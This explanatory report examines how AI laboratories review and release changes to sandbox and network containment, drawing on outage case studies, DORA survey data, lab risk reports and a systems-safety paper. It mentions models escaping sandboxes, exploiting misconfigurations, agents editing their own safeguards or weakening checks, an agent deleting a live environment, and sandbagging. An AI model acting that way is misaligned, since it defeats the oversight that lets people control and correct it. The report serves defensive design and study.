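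A formal check that "the sandbox can contact only approved addresses" would have correctly passed. The property that mattered was closer to "a user's files cannot reach another person's account", which SecGuru's formulas could not express because they describe addresses, ports and protocols but not accounts. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to check that requests to its interface come from the sandbox's own session.

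Comparing the old and new allowlists might not have helped either, because a service can gain functions while the list stays the same. Somebody who understands the service has to ask what an agent could do with it before anyone writes the formula.

Even a simple sentence can have several meanings. Brown and colleagues give the example "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", which could mean that every machine in A reaches every machine in B, that at least one does, or something in between. "Sandboxes cannot reach the internet" is similarly unclear about whether it covers connections through another server or traffic to the service that runs the AI model.

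Some definitions also require someone to choose a threshold. Zelkova can determine whether a policy allows public access, but AWS first had to define "public". According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), part of the definition is that the policy admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. If the threshold were 1,000, a policy that admitted 900 would not count as public under that condition, even if one of them belonged to an attacker.

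A property can also be too strict. A formal check considers every case, so Batfish reported violations that engineers did not care about, such as packets with false return addresses that the network would rightly drop. Many such reports can hide a real problem. The team reduced them by writing narrower queries for common tasks. Batfish now also shows users a packet that meets the property next to one that breaks it, so they can see the difference.

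### Who can change the checker

If the author of a change can also edit the property it is checked against, the change can pass because the property was changed. An agent that has to get a pull request past a failing check may decide in good faith that the check is out of date, much as the agents in Deng and colleagues' study sometimes cleared an error by weakening a security control.

AWS's example gives the checker some protection. Developers' policies are in a repository, the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions are in separate storage, and the commands that run the checks are in the build system's settings. A pull request to the repository therefore cannot change the standard it is checked against. Somebody still has to control who can edit the storage and the build system.

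A laboratory would need to protect several parts of a formal check:

- the properties and reference policies, including any thresholds
- the formal model and the version of the checking program
- the list of files that the program reads
- the setting that determines what happens after a failure or an "unknown" result

In AWS's example, when a pull request fails the checks, the system posts a comment and people decide whether to merge. The checks run again after merging, and the system deploys the policy only if they pass. If someone removed these later checks, developers would still see the same warnings on their pull requests, but the system would deploy a merged policy even if it had failed the earlier checks.

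Properties also sometimes need to change for good reasons. In Jayaraman and colleagues' work, engineers added contracts after each update to cover the new connections. If a laboratory froze its properties, its checks would soon fail on legitimate work, and people would start ignoring them. An edit to a property is itself a containment change, so the containment team should approve it before anyone uses the edited property to pass another change.

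### Flaws outside the proof

Checking firewall rules does not test whether the firewall enforces them. OpenAI's models escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw that a proof of correct settings would not have revealed. The risk may be greatest in software that a laboratory writes itself. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, but its own allowlist proxy had failed.

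Anthropic said in April that its training and test sandboxes may sometimes be misconfigured in ways that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could exploit to escape. It increasingly uses that model to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, but acknowledges that this relies on the model not deliberately holding back.

Formal checks can still limit the damage from an unknown flaw if the laboratory has a second barrier, such as a separate firewall beyond the proxy. Batfish can check whether all traffic between two points passes through a particular device. A laboratory could run this check after every network change to confirm that no route from a sandbox to the internet bypasses the firewall.

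## Delay, emergency changes and levels of review

A formal check takes seconds, but a human approver may not open a pull request until the next day. This delay is the main drawback of special review, and it can weaken containment as well as slow down work.

Delay grows faster than workload. Suppose a containment team can review 12 changes a day and receives 10, at irregular times. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

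1 ÷ (12 − 10) = 0.5 working days

If agents raise the number of changes by 15%, to 11.5 a day, the average wait quadruples to two working days.

An engineer who expects to wait two days for each new domain has a reason to put ten of them in one request, or to ask for a wildcard that covers them all. The approvers then see fewer changes, but each one is larger and harder to judge. She could also avoid the queue by running the job somewhere the containment team doesn't control. Clinton mentions a mild version of this problem at Anthropic, which tries to avoid "shadow IT" (systems that staff set up without the security team) by steering non-technical staff towards a company platform for hosting their apps. If strict review pushes agents onto shadow IT, the riskiest work may happen outside the well-protected official sandboxes.

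### What DORA found about formal approval

The best-known evidence for this objection comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people and sorted their teams into four groups by how often the teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the teams recovered from failures, and what share of their changes failed. In the lowest group, about 12% of teams, a change took between one and six months to reach users, and roughly half of changes failed. The typical failure rate in the other groups was 15% or less.

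Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes at their organisation needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data also supported its hypothesis that extra approvals slow the process and lead to larger, less frequent releases, which are more likely to fail. The researchers' 2018 book *Accelerate* had similarly found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed, according to a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

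The ratio of 2.6 is less decisive than it sounds. If half of the respondents worked under formal approval, about 17% of them would be in the lowest group, compared with 7% of the rest, so most organisations with formal approval would still avoid that group.

The survey also can't show whether heavy approval causes poor performance. It collected data at only one point in time, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after trouble with their releases, so poor performance could also lead to heavy approval. DORA recruited respondents through email lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that the sample probably covers only organisations familiar with DevOps, a set of methods that favours frequent, automated releases. The statistical link between change approval and delivery performance met a threshold of *p* < 0.05, while most links in DORA's model met *p* < 0.001.

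Supporters of special review would be only partly right to reply that DORA's results concern approval of all changes, while they want review for only a small class. The survey question covered "significant changes", and many respondents would probably count a change to network limits as significant.

DORA's survey gives a laboratory good reason to expect special review to slow changes down, but it doesn't measure whether approvers catch excessive access. It counts a change as failed if the change degrades service and someone has to fix it. The new allowlist line in the data-loading example degrades nothing, so it would count as a success.

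DORA recommends that a teammate approve every change, with automated checks in support. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* calls it a mistake to put all changes through the same process, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. It also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. This is a problem for independent approvers, who may know little about the project even if they know the network well.

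A laboratory can reduce the delay without removing the approver. In the 2019 survey, respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. A containment team could publish what it usually refuses, what evidence it wants and how soon it will answer. If engineers know that approval takes two hours for a single domain and two days for a wildcard, they have a reason to request the single domain.

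### Configuration with lighter checks than code

Most of the evidence that configuration changes deserve this much review comes from outages. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei et al., 2016) analysed 103 reports that Google's staff wrote over two years about large failures of its networks. In nearly 70 cases, planned work was under way on the part of the network that failed.

Planned work included software rollouts and part replacements as well as configuration changes, and it did not always cause the failure. Govindan and colleagues also warn against calculating how often planned work goes wrong, because Google writes reports only for new kinds of failure. The study shows that failures cluster around changes, but it does not show that configuration changes are the most dangerous kind.

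Google's engineers try to release new features and configuration every week rather than make fewer changes, because they have found small updates safer and easier to verify than a large batch saved up over a year. They also argue that if changes are rare, the network's code for handling them rarely runs. This judgement comes from one company's experience, but it agrees with DORA's finding about large batches.

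Three more recent outages show a narrower problem, in which a company released its code carefully but its configuration much less carefully. CrowdStrike makes software that watches computers for signs of attack. Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. The table draws on CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

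| Outage | How the company released code | How it released the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Automated and manual tests, then its own staff, early adopters and finally all customers, who could stay one or two versions behind | An automated validator, then customers' machines with no stages |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Employees' traffic first, then growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal | A fresh file every few minutes, sent to the whole network |
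| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | The same stages | A setting that reached every server within seconds |

CrowdStrike's configuration specified which behaviour its program should look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one type of update listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the last input, so the program never read it. On 19 July, a new update required a specific value for that input. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

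CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online. The company had released the update partly because earlier ones had worked, much as Rogers had lowered its risk rating after several successful phases.

Another approver would have seen an update that matched its definition, and would have had to count the inputs in a different part of the program to find the fault. Loading the update on a few test computers would have quickly revealed the fault. CrowdStrike now tests every new update this way and releases it in stages.

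Cloudflare's November outage started with a change to database permissions that was supposed to make queries more secure and reliable. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change caused duplicate rows in the query that supplied its bot-detection software with a file. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 entries, which caused the software that routes traffic to fail. Errors began at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

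Cloudflare had been releasing the permission change gradually, but this didn't help because the system built a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. The file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the database, so websites failed, recovered and failed again, which led staff to suspect an attack. A laboratory that generates its allowlists from templates could have the same problem if it released the template in stages but sent the resulting list everywhere at once.

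In December 2025, Cloudflare staff began gradually increasing how much of each web request the company's firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so staff turned it off using the system that updates every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and websites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

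An approver would probably have agreed to turn off a testing tool that had no effect on customers, and the staff were following a standard procedure. Reviewing the underlying code might have helped, though. Cloudflare now has AI reviewers that check code against written rules and call for a manual review when it doesn't follow them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) claims that these rules would have prevented both outages by catching the faulty code before it was merged. That may be true, but Cloudflare wrote the rules after it knew which mistakes to look for.

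### Staged release

A staged release applies a change to a small group of machines first and extends it to more only if those machines keep working properly. At Cloudflare, the team responsible for a service decides in advance how to measure success, how long to wait at each stage and what to do if a stage fails. The system reverses a failed change automatically. By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended this method to most of its internal configuration changes. Google has released some software more slowly. Govindan and colleagues describe starting with 0.1% of one type of switch in a small cluster and watching for days before each expansion.

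The size of the first group determines which faults it can reveal. A handful of machines is enough to reveal a fault that breaks every machine. If a fault breaks one machine in 1,000, a first group of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a broken one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

Staged release is less effective at catching containment mistakes than outages, because the system checks for crashes and errors, and excessive access causes neither. The allowlist line for the data-loading program would have passed every stage. A laboratory would need to add checks that detect excessive access, such as connection tests from the sandboxes in each group, or a comparison of their outgoing traffic with that of sandboxes on the old settings. Stages would also limit the damage from an unnoticed mistake. If 20 of 2,000 sandboxes have the new setting for a week, the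 other 1,980 are not exposed during that time.

A laboratory could copy another of Google's safeguards almost directly. A misconfigured wildcard once took hundreds of devices out of service instead of the intended two. For potentially large changes, Google now requires one list of the devices to change and another of those to leave alone, from two different data sources. The software rejects the change if the lists are inconsistent.

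In the earlier example, a new default gave network access to 15 projects whose files were not in the pull request. An engineer could have listed the one project that needed access, while the inventory listed 39 that must not gain it. The software would then have rejected the change, even if nobody remembered which projects relied on the default.

### "Tighten fast, loosen slowly"

If delay is a serious burden, a laboratory could delay only the changes that most need it. A common-sense rule is to tighten limits quickly and loosen them slowly. Delaying a loosening change holds up somebody's work, while delaying a tightening change leaves a known hole open. If that hole has a 1% chance each day of leading to $1 million of harm, each day of delay has an expected cost of $10,000. Mistakenly blocking something is also easier to notice and undo than mistakenly allowing it.

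The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are a warning against applying the rule too literally. In each case, a company took down its customers' systems with a change it had made quickly to protect them. CrowdStrike's update was meant to collect information on new attack techniques. Cloudflare sends out its bot-detection file often because attackers keep changing their methods, and in December it was responding to a security flaw.

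Cloudflare also deployed faster than the threat required. It concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In both outages, automated monitoring detected the problem about three minutes after the errors began. A five-minute pause after updating a small group of servers might have prevented most of the harm, although errors on a small group would have been harder to detect. A laboratory that needs to tighten containment quickly should skip the wait for a second approver but still release the change in stages of a few minutes each.

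A protective change can also lock out the people who need to repair it. In both outages, Cloudflare's access controls slowed its staff by keeping them from the tools they needed. During the November outage, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed.

Containment code also needs a safe response to settings it can't read. Cloudflare's software now falls back on the last settings that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If there are none, the software either lets traffic through without the check ("fail open") or stops it ("fail close"). Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection because it would rather admit some bots than take websites offline. An egress proxy at a laboratory should fail closed, since failing open would give every sandbox unrestricted internet access. Falling back on the last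 working settings is also risky, because if the team has just removed a dangerous domain and the new list is unreadable, the proxy will go back to a list that still permits that domain.

### Emergency changes

An emergency change goes through a faster procedure and gets a full review afterwards. Cloudflare's "break glass" procedure lets certain people gain extra privileges to make urgent repairs during a serious incident. Before the 2025 outages, only a handful of people could use it, and it gave them access to few tools. Cloudflare also protects its internal systems with its own products, so a network failure could cut off the staff trying to fix it.

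Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Practice matters because people rarely use emergency tools in ordinary work. In December, staff disabled the testing tool with a kill switch that had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule before. A laboratory that relies on a command to stop all its agents should test that command on every type of sandbox it runs.

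Cloudflare wanted more people to have emergency access because its main concern was restoring service. When changes affect containment, each additional person with that access can also bypass ordinary review. A laboratory could let many people shut agents down but very few give agents more access.

Cloudflare's reports describe who can make emergency changes and how staff rehearse them, but not how staff later undo them. After the November outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who had approved any emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them or they were "now permanent workarounds". Emergency changes that become permanent are one source of drift.

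A procedure for emergency containment changes could work like this:

1. One person on the containment team's duty rota may tighten a limit or stop a group of agents. Loosening a limit takes two people from the rota, even in an emergency. No AI agent may declare an emergency or use the procedure.
2. The system records who made the change and why, saves the old and new settings, and opens a review. Somebody who did not take part in the incident has two working days to complete it.
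3. A loosening change ends automatically after 24 hours. Anyone who wants to keep it has to submit it for ordinary review.
4. A tightening change stays in place until the reviewer decides, because ending it automatically would reopen the hole.
5. If the review is late, the system alerts the head of the team and refuses any extension of the emergency access.

These periods are only examples, but software should enforce whichever ones the team chooses, because people who have just finished handling an incident usually have other work waiting. The team should also test that temporary access ends.

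DORA suggests making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too. This may be possible for most containment changes if an approver is always on duty. A laboratory should track how often people use the emergency route. If the share of containment changes that go through it rises from 2% to 20%, engineers are probably using it to avoid a slow queue, and adding approvers would help more than tightening the definition of an emergency.

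### Risk tiers at Anthropic and Amazon

Anthropic requires human approval only for its riskier code. According to Clinton, the company sorts its codebase into tiers by risk and decides how much review to automate in each. Where AI reviewers can approve changes, the system logs each approval with the signals and reasoning behind it. People then check a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

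The weighting can greatly increase the number of harmful changes that people check. Suppose AI reviewers approve 10,000 changes in a month, ten of them harmful, and people have time to check 100. A random sample would include a harmful change only about once in ten months. Now suppose eight of the ten are among the 500 changes with the highest risk scores, and people take 80 of their 100 checks from that group. They would check an average of 1.3 harmful changes a month. The gain depends entirely on harmful changes getting high scores. If they usually look routine, as the deleted filter did at Rogers, the weighting directs people away from them.

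New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in what Clinton calls "shadow mode", in which they post comments for people to approve until they have earned trust. The security team also tests them by trying to insert malicious changes. These tests are a better basis for trust than a period without incidents, because the team knows how many bad changes it planted. Clinton does not publish the results.

Clinton also points to Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This suggests that less human approval need not lead to more outages, but the figures, like DORA's survey, leave out mistakes that cause no downtime.

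Sampling after approval suits changes that a team can undo at little cost. It suits loosening changes poorly, because nobody can recover data that has already left a sandbox. A laboratory could grade its containment changes as follows:

| Change | Approval | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on access or checks, confirmed by software | Automated, with sampling | Ordinary |
| Tightens a limit and does nothing else | One approver, or review afterwards if it is urgent | Stages lasting minutes |
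| Adds access for one project | The requester and one independent approver | That project's sandboxes only |
| Loosens a shared default or weakens a check | The requester and two independent approvers | Stages lasting days, with connection tests |

The grades can be wrong. Govindan and colleagues describe a power upgrade at Google that engineers judged safe and expected to reduce a cluster's network capacity by about 30%. It removed more than half. Google has since replaced such rough estimates with an automated tool. Its engineers also recommend reassessing risk at every step, since conditions may change after the first assessment. A containment change should move to a stricter grade if, for instance, a connection test during release reveals access that the pull request did not mention.

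Amazon reportedly chose a broader rule. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, gives a second-hand account of several Amazon outages that it links to AI tools. It says that in March 2026 Amazon began a 90-day programme covering about 335 of its most important systems. Two people had to approve every change before it went live, and senior engineers had to approve AI-written code from junior colleagues.

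Docker has a commercial interest in the story and reports no results from the programme. If its description is accurate, the senior approval rule has the usual weakness of rules based on authorship, and it would not apply to a senior engineer's AI-written change. Approval rules for code also do not cover an agent that acts directly on a live system. Docker says that in the earliest outage it describes, in December 2025, an agent with an engineer's full permissions deleted a live environment while trying to fix a small bug.

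## What laboratories, security frameworks and regulators have published

AI laboratories have published more about who may access a model's weights than about who may change its containment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, so rules about weights are meant mainly to prevent theft.

The two subjects overlap, because a limit on outgoing traffic makes weights harder to steal and restricts what an agent can reach. But nobody in the data-loading example asked for access to weights, so a rule requiring two people to approve such access would not have applied to the new allowlist line.

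The documents also differ in how binding they are. Some describe what a laboratory says it already does, some contain promises that the laboratory can revise, and a few are laws. None of them shows that a safeguard works, so what outsiders have been able to check also matters.

### Two people for access to weights

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a two-person rule already in use. A second employee must approve "access requests for model weights and other sensitive resources", which makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over one employee's account to gain access to them.

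Containment settings could count as "other sensitive resources" under this rule, but the published list of controls doesn't define the term, and Anthropic redacted part of the accompanying note for public safety. Because the rule covers only getting access, an employee with approved access might still be able to change a containment setting alone, unless code review or another rule prevents it.

This gap matters for weights too, because some of the controls that protect them also contain the model. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes of weights takes longer and is easier to detect. As a hypothetical example, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours at a limit of 100 megabits a second, but 27 minutes if someone raised the limit to 10 gigabits a second. Raising the limit doesn't require requesting access to the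 weights, and Anthropic's list includes no approver for that change.

Anthropic designed these protections against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Anthropic probably meant people, but its current safety plans count AI systems as insiders too. A coding agent with persistent access to those systems would fit the definition, and in February Anthropic did not claim that its controls could stop such an insider.

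### How Anthropic describes its own practice

Anthropic has reported that in February an AI monitor read pull requests and looked for differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects, which is a useful check for allowlist edits. Anthropic also ran the invariant tests described earlier. The monitor mostly covered infrastructure code, because researchers merged their code into the main codebase less consistently, so it might not have checked a sandbox setting in a research project.

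A separate AI supervisor monitored employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of code edits and commands, along with earlier actions in the same session. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining flags and about 20 full transcripts a week.

Anthropic tested the supervisor on sessions in which a model had misbehaved on purpose:

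- It caught 91% of 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks.
- It caught all 37 simple sessions from the UK AI Security Institute, which came from a test setting for infrastructure code.
- It caught 98% of 46 sessions from researchers on a training programme.
- It caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to include an attack.

Of these, the institute's sessions most closely resemble containment changes, but an older model produced them and Anthropic calls them simple. The tests also left out the model that removes false alarms, so they don't show how many real problems would have reached a person.

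Anthropic says that by 31 August it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. With this default, allowing a new connection requires a change that loosens the restrictions, which a reviewer can examine. Anthropic also admitted that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it searched recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

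Anthropic's August risk report covers containment at greater length, with separate parts on weight security, sandboxes in training and evaluations, review of pull requests, and sandboxes for internal agents. This separation is useful because it keeps a strong result for weight security from being taken as evidence about the other areas. But a description of how infrastructure changes are reviewed does not guarantee that nobody can loosen a limit without review.

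### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The July version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's website. The policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic recommends that, once developers rely heavily on models that could carry out sabotage, each developer make a strong argument that its models won't do so. The argument would probably include some combination of measures, one of which is "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review". For its own part, Anthropic promises to report on its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry standard, but doesn't guarantee it.

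Anthropic's promise about safeguards described in risk reports is more useful for containment. Anthropic will keep its practice in line with those descriptions or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If it stopped reviewing infrastructure changes before they merged, it would therefore have to disclose this if it considered the change noteworthy. Anthropic will also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

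US reactor operators need permission before they weaken a security plan, whereas Anthropic promises only to report a change afterwards. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each covers its practices up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. A change made just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. The reports would probably leave out a single allowlist entry, which is reasonable, but they might also leave out 50 entries that nobody had considered together.

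Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* contains goals rather than firm commitments. As of 19 October 2026, the company aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. If those records included configuration changes, Anthropic could use them to find limits that had loosened gradually, though it doesn't mention this use in the published goal.

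### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. A developer at security level 4 (SL4) should be able to stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and one at SL5 should be able to stop most of their top-priority operations.

Anthropic's policy refers to these levels in its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that developers have security roughly equal to SL4 once their models can replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, or can automate much of AI research. Anthropic says the right level depends on which attackers remain outside any agreed safety regime.

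A security level for weights is a poor measure of containment. A laboratory could protect its weights well and still let its agents contact far more websites than their tasks require, or it could seal its sandboxes but keep the weights on a poorly protected server.

Stronger isolation could help with both problems, because editing an allowlist can't connect a network to the internet if it has no physical or other link to it. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would slow down work, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need. The roadmap describes this work as exploratory, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's ordinary sandboxes are isolated in this way.

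### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also contain security commitments that become stricter as models become more capable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the 2025 versions and reports that these commitments cover threats from inside the company as well as outside.

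In March 2026, OpenAI said that its internal coding agents could inspect the code of their own safeguards, "or even attempt to modify those safeguards". It described an AI monitor that covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviewed sessions about 30 minutes after they ended. Over five months, the monitor produced around 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly 46 a week, which a small team could plausibly investigate.

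A monitor of this kind could detect an agent editing a sandbox setting, but perhaps not in time. If a colleague approves the edit within ten minutes and the system deploys it at once, the alert arrives after the new setting is in use. For containment changes, a laboratory could hold the merge until the monitor has finished, which would add half an hour to a small number of changes, much less than the two-day wait in the earlier queue example.

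### Duties under California and EU law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, binds developers of the most advanced models. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it requires them to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk and to manage the risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A sandbox is one defence against that risk, so a developer would struggle to assess the risk properly without considering containment.

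SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not specify how many people must approve a change to a sandbox. A large developer that wrote two-person approval of containment changes into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow that rule. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not automatically create such a requirement, because the company addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

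The EU's AI Act is also binding. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the Act, but signing the code is optional. The table separates the legal duties from Anthropic's voluntary measures.

| Measure | Source | Binding by law? | What it means for containment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including models circumventing oversight | SB 53 | Yes | Containment is relevant, but the developer chooses the review process |
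| Summarise that risk every quarter | SB 53 | Yes | Could reveal weaker containment after the change |
| Report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | SB 53 | Yes | Applies after something has gone wrong |
| Evaluate and mitigate systemic risks | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is, but signing the code is optional | Could include containment, but the general duty sets no number of approvers |
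| Keep to published safeguards or report noteworthy deviations | Anthropic's policy | No | Covers changes to described safeguards, usually after they happen |
| Have a second employee approve access to weights and other sensitive resources | Anthropic's described practice | No | Unclear for containment settings |

SB 53 also protects employees who report safety concerns. This could matter more for containment than a quarterly summary, since an engineer may know long before anything goes wrong that her team routinely skips a review.

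### A safety analysis of a generic laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to look for gaps in these arrangements. They analysed an imaginary laboratory whose coding agents can change its code and infrastructure. They based its safeguards on laws and on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumed some details that these sources left out.

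They were concerned about loss of control, which they define as when people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. If agents propose more infrastructure changes than people can understand, and the laboratory keeps merging them, people may lose control even though every sandbox still works.

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), tests whether the plan for a system is complete. Carlucci and colleagues combined the public documents into one description of how the laboratory works. For each safeguard, they recorded who takes the action, what it affects and how that person or program finds out whether it worked. They marked any detail the documents did not supply as absent instead of guessing. They then compared the plan with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each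 requirement met, violated or unknown. They treated every unknown as something a laboratory should disclose.

The result was a table of 21 relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents described enforcement fairly well, but said much less about who decides what to enforce:

| Safeguard or power | Who or what carries it out | Who sets the policy or holds the authority |
|---|---|---|
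| Access to sensitive resources | Security systems | Nobody named |
| Limits on agents' commands | An automated allowlist | Nobody named |
| Invariant tests | A testing program | Nobody named |
| Sandboxes | The program that creates them | Nobody named |
| Temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit | The executive-level safety officer | The same officer |
| Pausing, restricting or replacing a model already in use | Nobody named | Nobody named |

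The first four rows are the most important for containment. A proxy can enforce an allowlist perfectly while the list grows steadily more permissive. If nobody owns the list, engineers who want new entries have a reason to add them, but nobody has a reason to remove any. If a laboratory adds two domains a week, its agents can reach 104 more sites after a year, without anyone having considered whether they should have that much access.

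Carlucci and colleagues argue that code review won't catch a gradual weakening of containment, because reviewers judge one change at a time. That is mostly right, but an invariant test can catch it by checking the combined result of all changes so far. A test that limits the list of allowed external domains to 50 would fail when the 51st was added, however slowly the list had grown. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide what happens when the test fails, so the test works only if the laboratory has named an owner for the policy.

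Carlucci and colleagues call the last two rows an asymmetry because the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can reduce it. However, their table also lists the safety officer as having general authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the gap is narrower. The documents don't name a person who can quickly restrict a model that is already running. A laboratory needs to settle this before an emergency, so that staff who find an open sandbox at night know who can stop the agents using it.

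### How sound controls can fail late or wear away

In the second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from a harmful outcome and identify the actions that could lead to it. An action can be dangerous because someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or stops too soon. In one of the paper's examples, the order to shut down an agent arrives after the agent has done harm. The warning may have reached the safety team late, or the team may have understood the danger but needed permission to act.

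Agents' speed makes this problem worse. An agent that acts every ten seconds will take 180 actions during a 30-minute delay, so the safety team could follow its procedure correctly and still be too late. This is another reason to let one person stop agents in an emergency.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when nothing breaks. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

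- **Shared drift.** The same busy team sets permissions, review rules and alert levels. Exceptions pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that never seem to find anything, and the number of pull requests grows while the review rules stay the same. All the safeguards then weaken in the same direction.
- **A new model.** An upgrade changes what agents can do overnight, but the monitors still have settings that suited the previous model.
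- **Agents' code as the standard.** Agents write tests and documentation that later agents and reviewers use to decide what is normal. If the agents have a consistent bias, it becomes part of the standard.
- **Persuasive explanations.** A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code may simply confirm it, much like a nurse in a primed check.

Shared drift is a particular problem for a laboratory that relies on several layers of safeguards. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful changes and a monitor independently misses 10% of those, 1% get past both. If a heavier workload triples both miss rates to 30%, the share that gets past both rises ninefold, to 9%. These rates are invented, and the paper reports no measurements of its own.

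The paper's main limitation is that it covers laboratories' public descriptions of their work rather than the work itself. Carlucci and colleagues note that something missing from public documents may still exist in practice. For example, a company may have an owner for every allowlist but not have published the name. They also used language models to help read the documents and suggest possible failures, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have found different failures.

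The paper doesn't rank the dangers, because that would require data that laboratories don't publish. It also drops two patterns that seemed unrealistic with the safeguards it assumes, including one about data leaking as a side effect of ordinary work. The FRAM analysis doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid controls. The paper is therefore best used as a list of questions for a laboratory. A laboratory can answer "Who owns this allowlist?" in a minute, and if nobody there knows, it has found a gap.

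### What METR could check

The most detailed outside reviews of these safeguards come from METR. In March, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it had access to an unredacted version and other materials. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

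METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about containment inside Anthropic, because the public doesn't use the company's internal systems.

METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment, which might be less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR also brought measurements of the model to the review, such as how long a software task it can complete (METR, 2026). These measurements help estimate how dangerous a hole in a sandbox would be, but they don't show whether the sandbox has one.

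A month after that review, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report.

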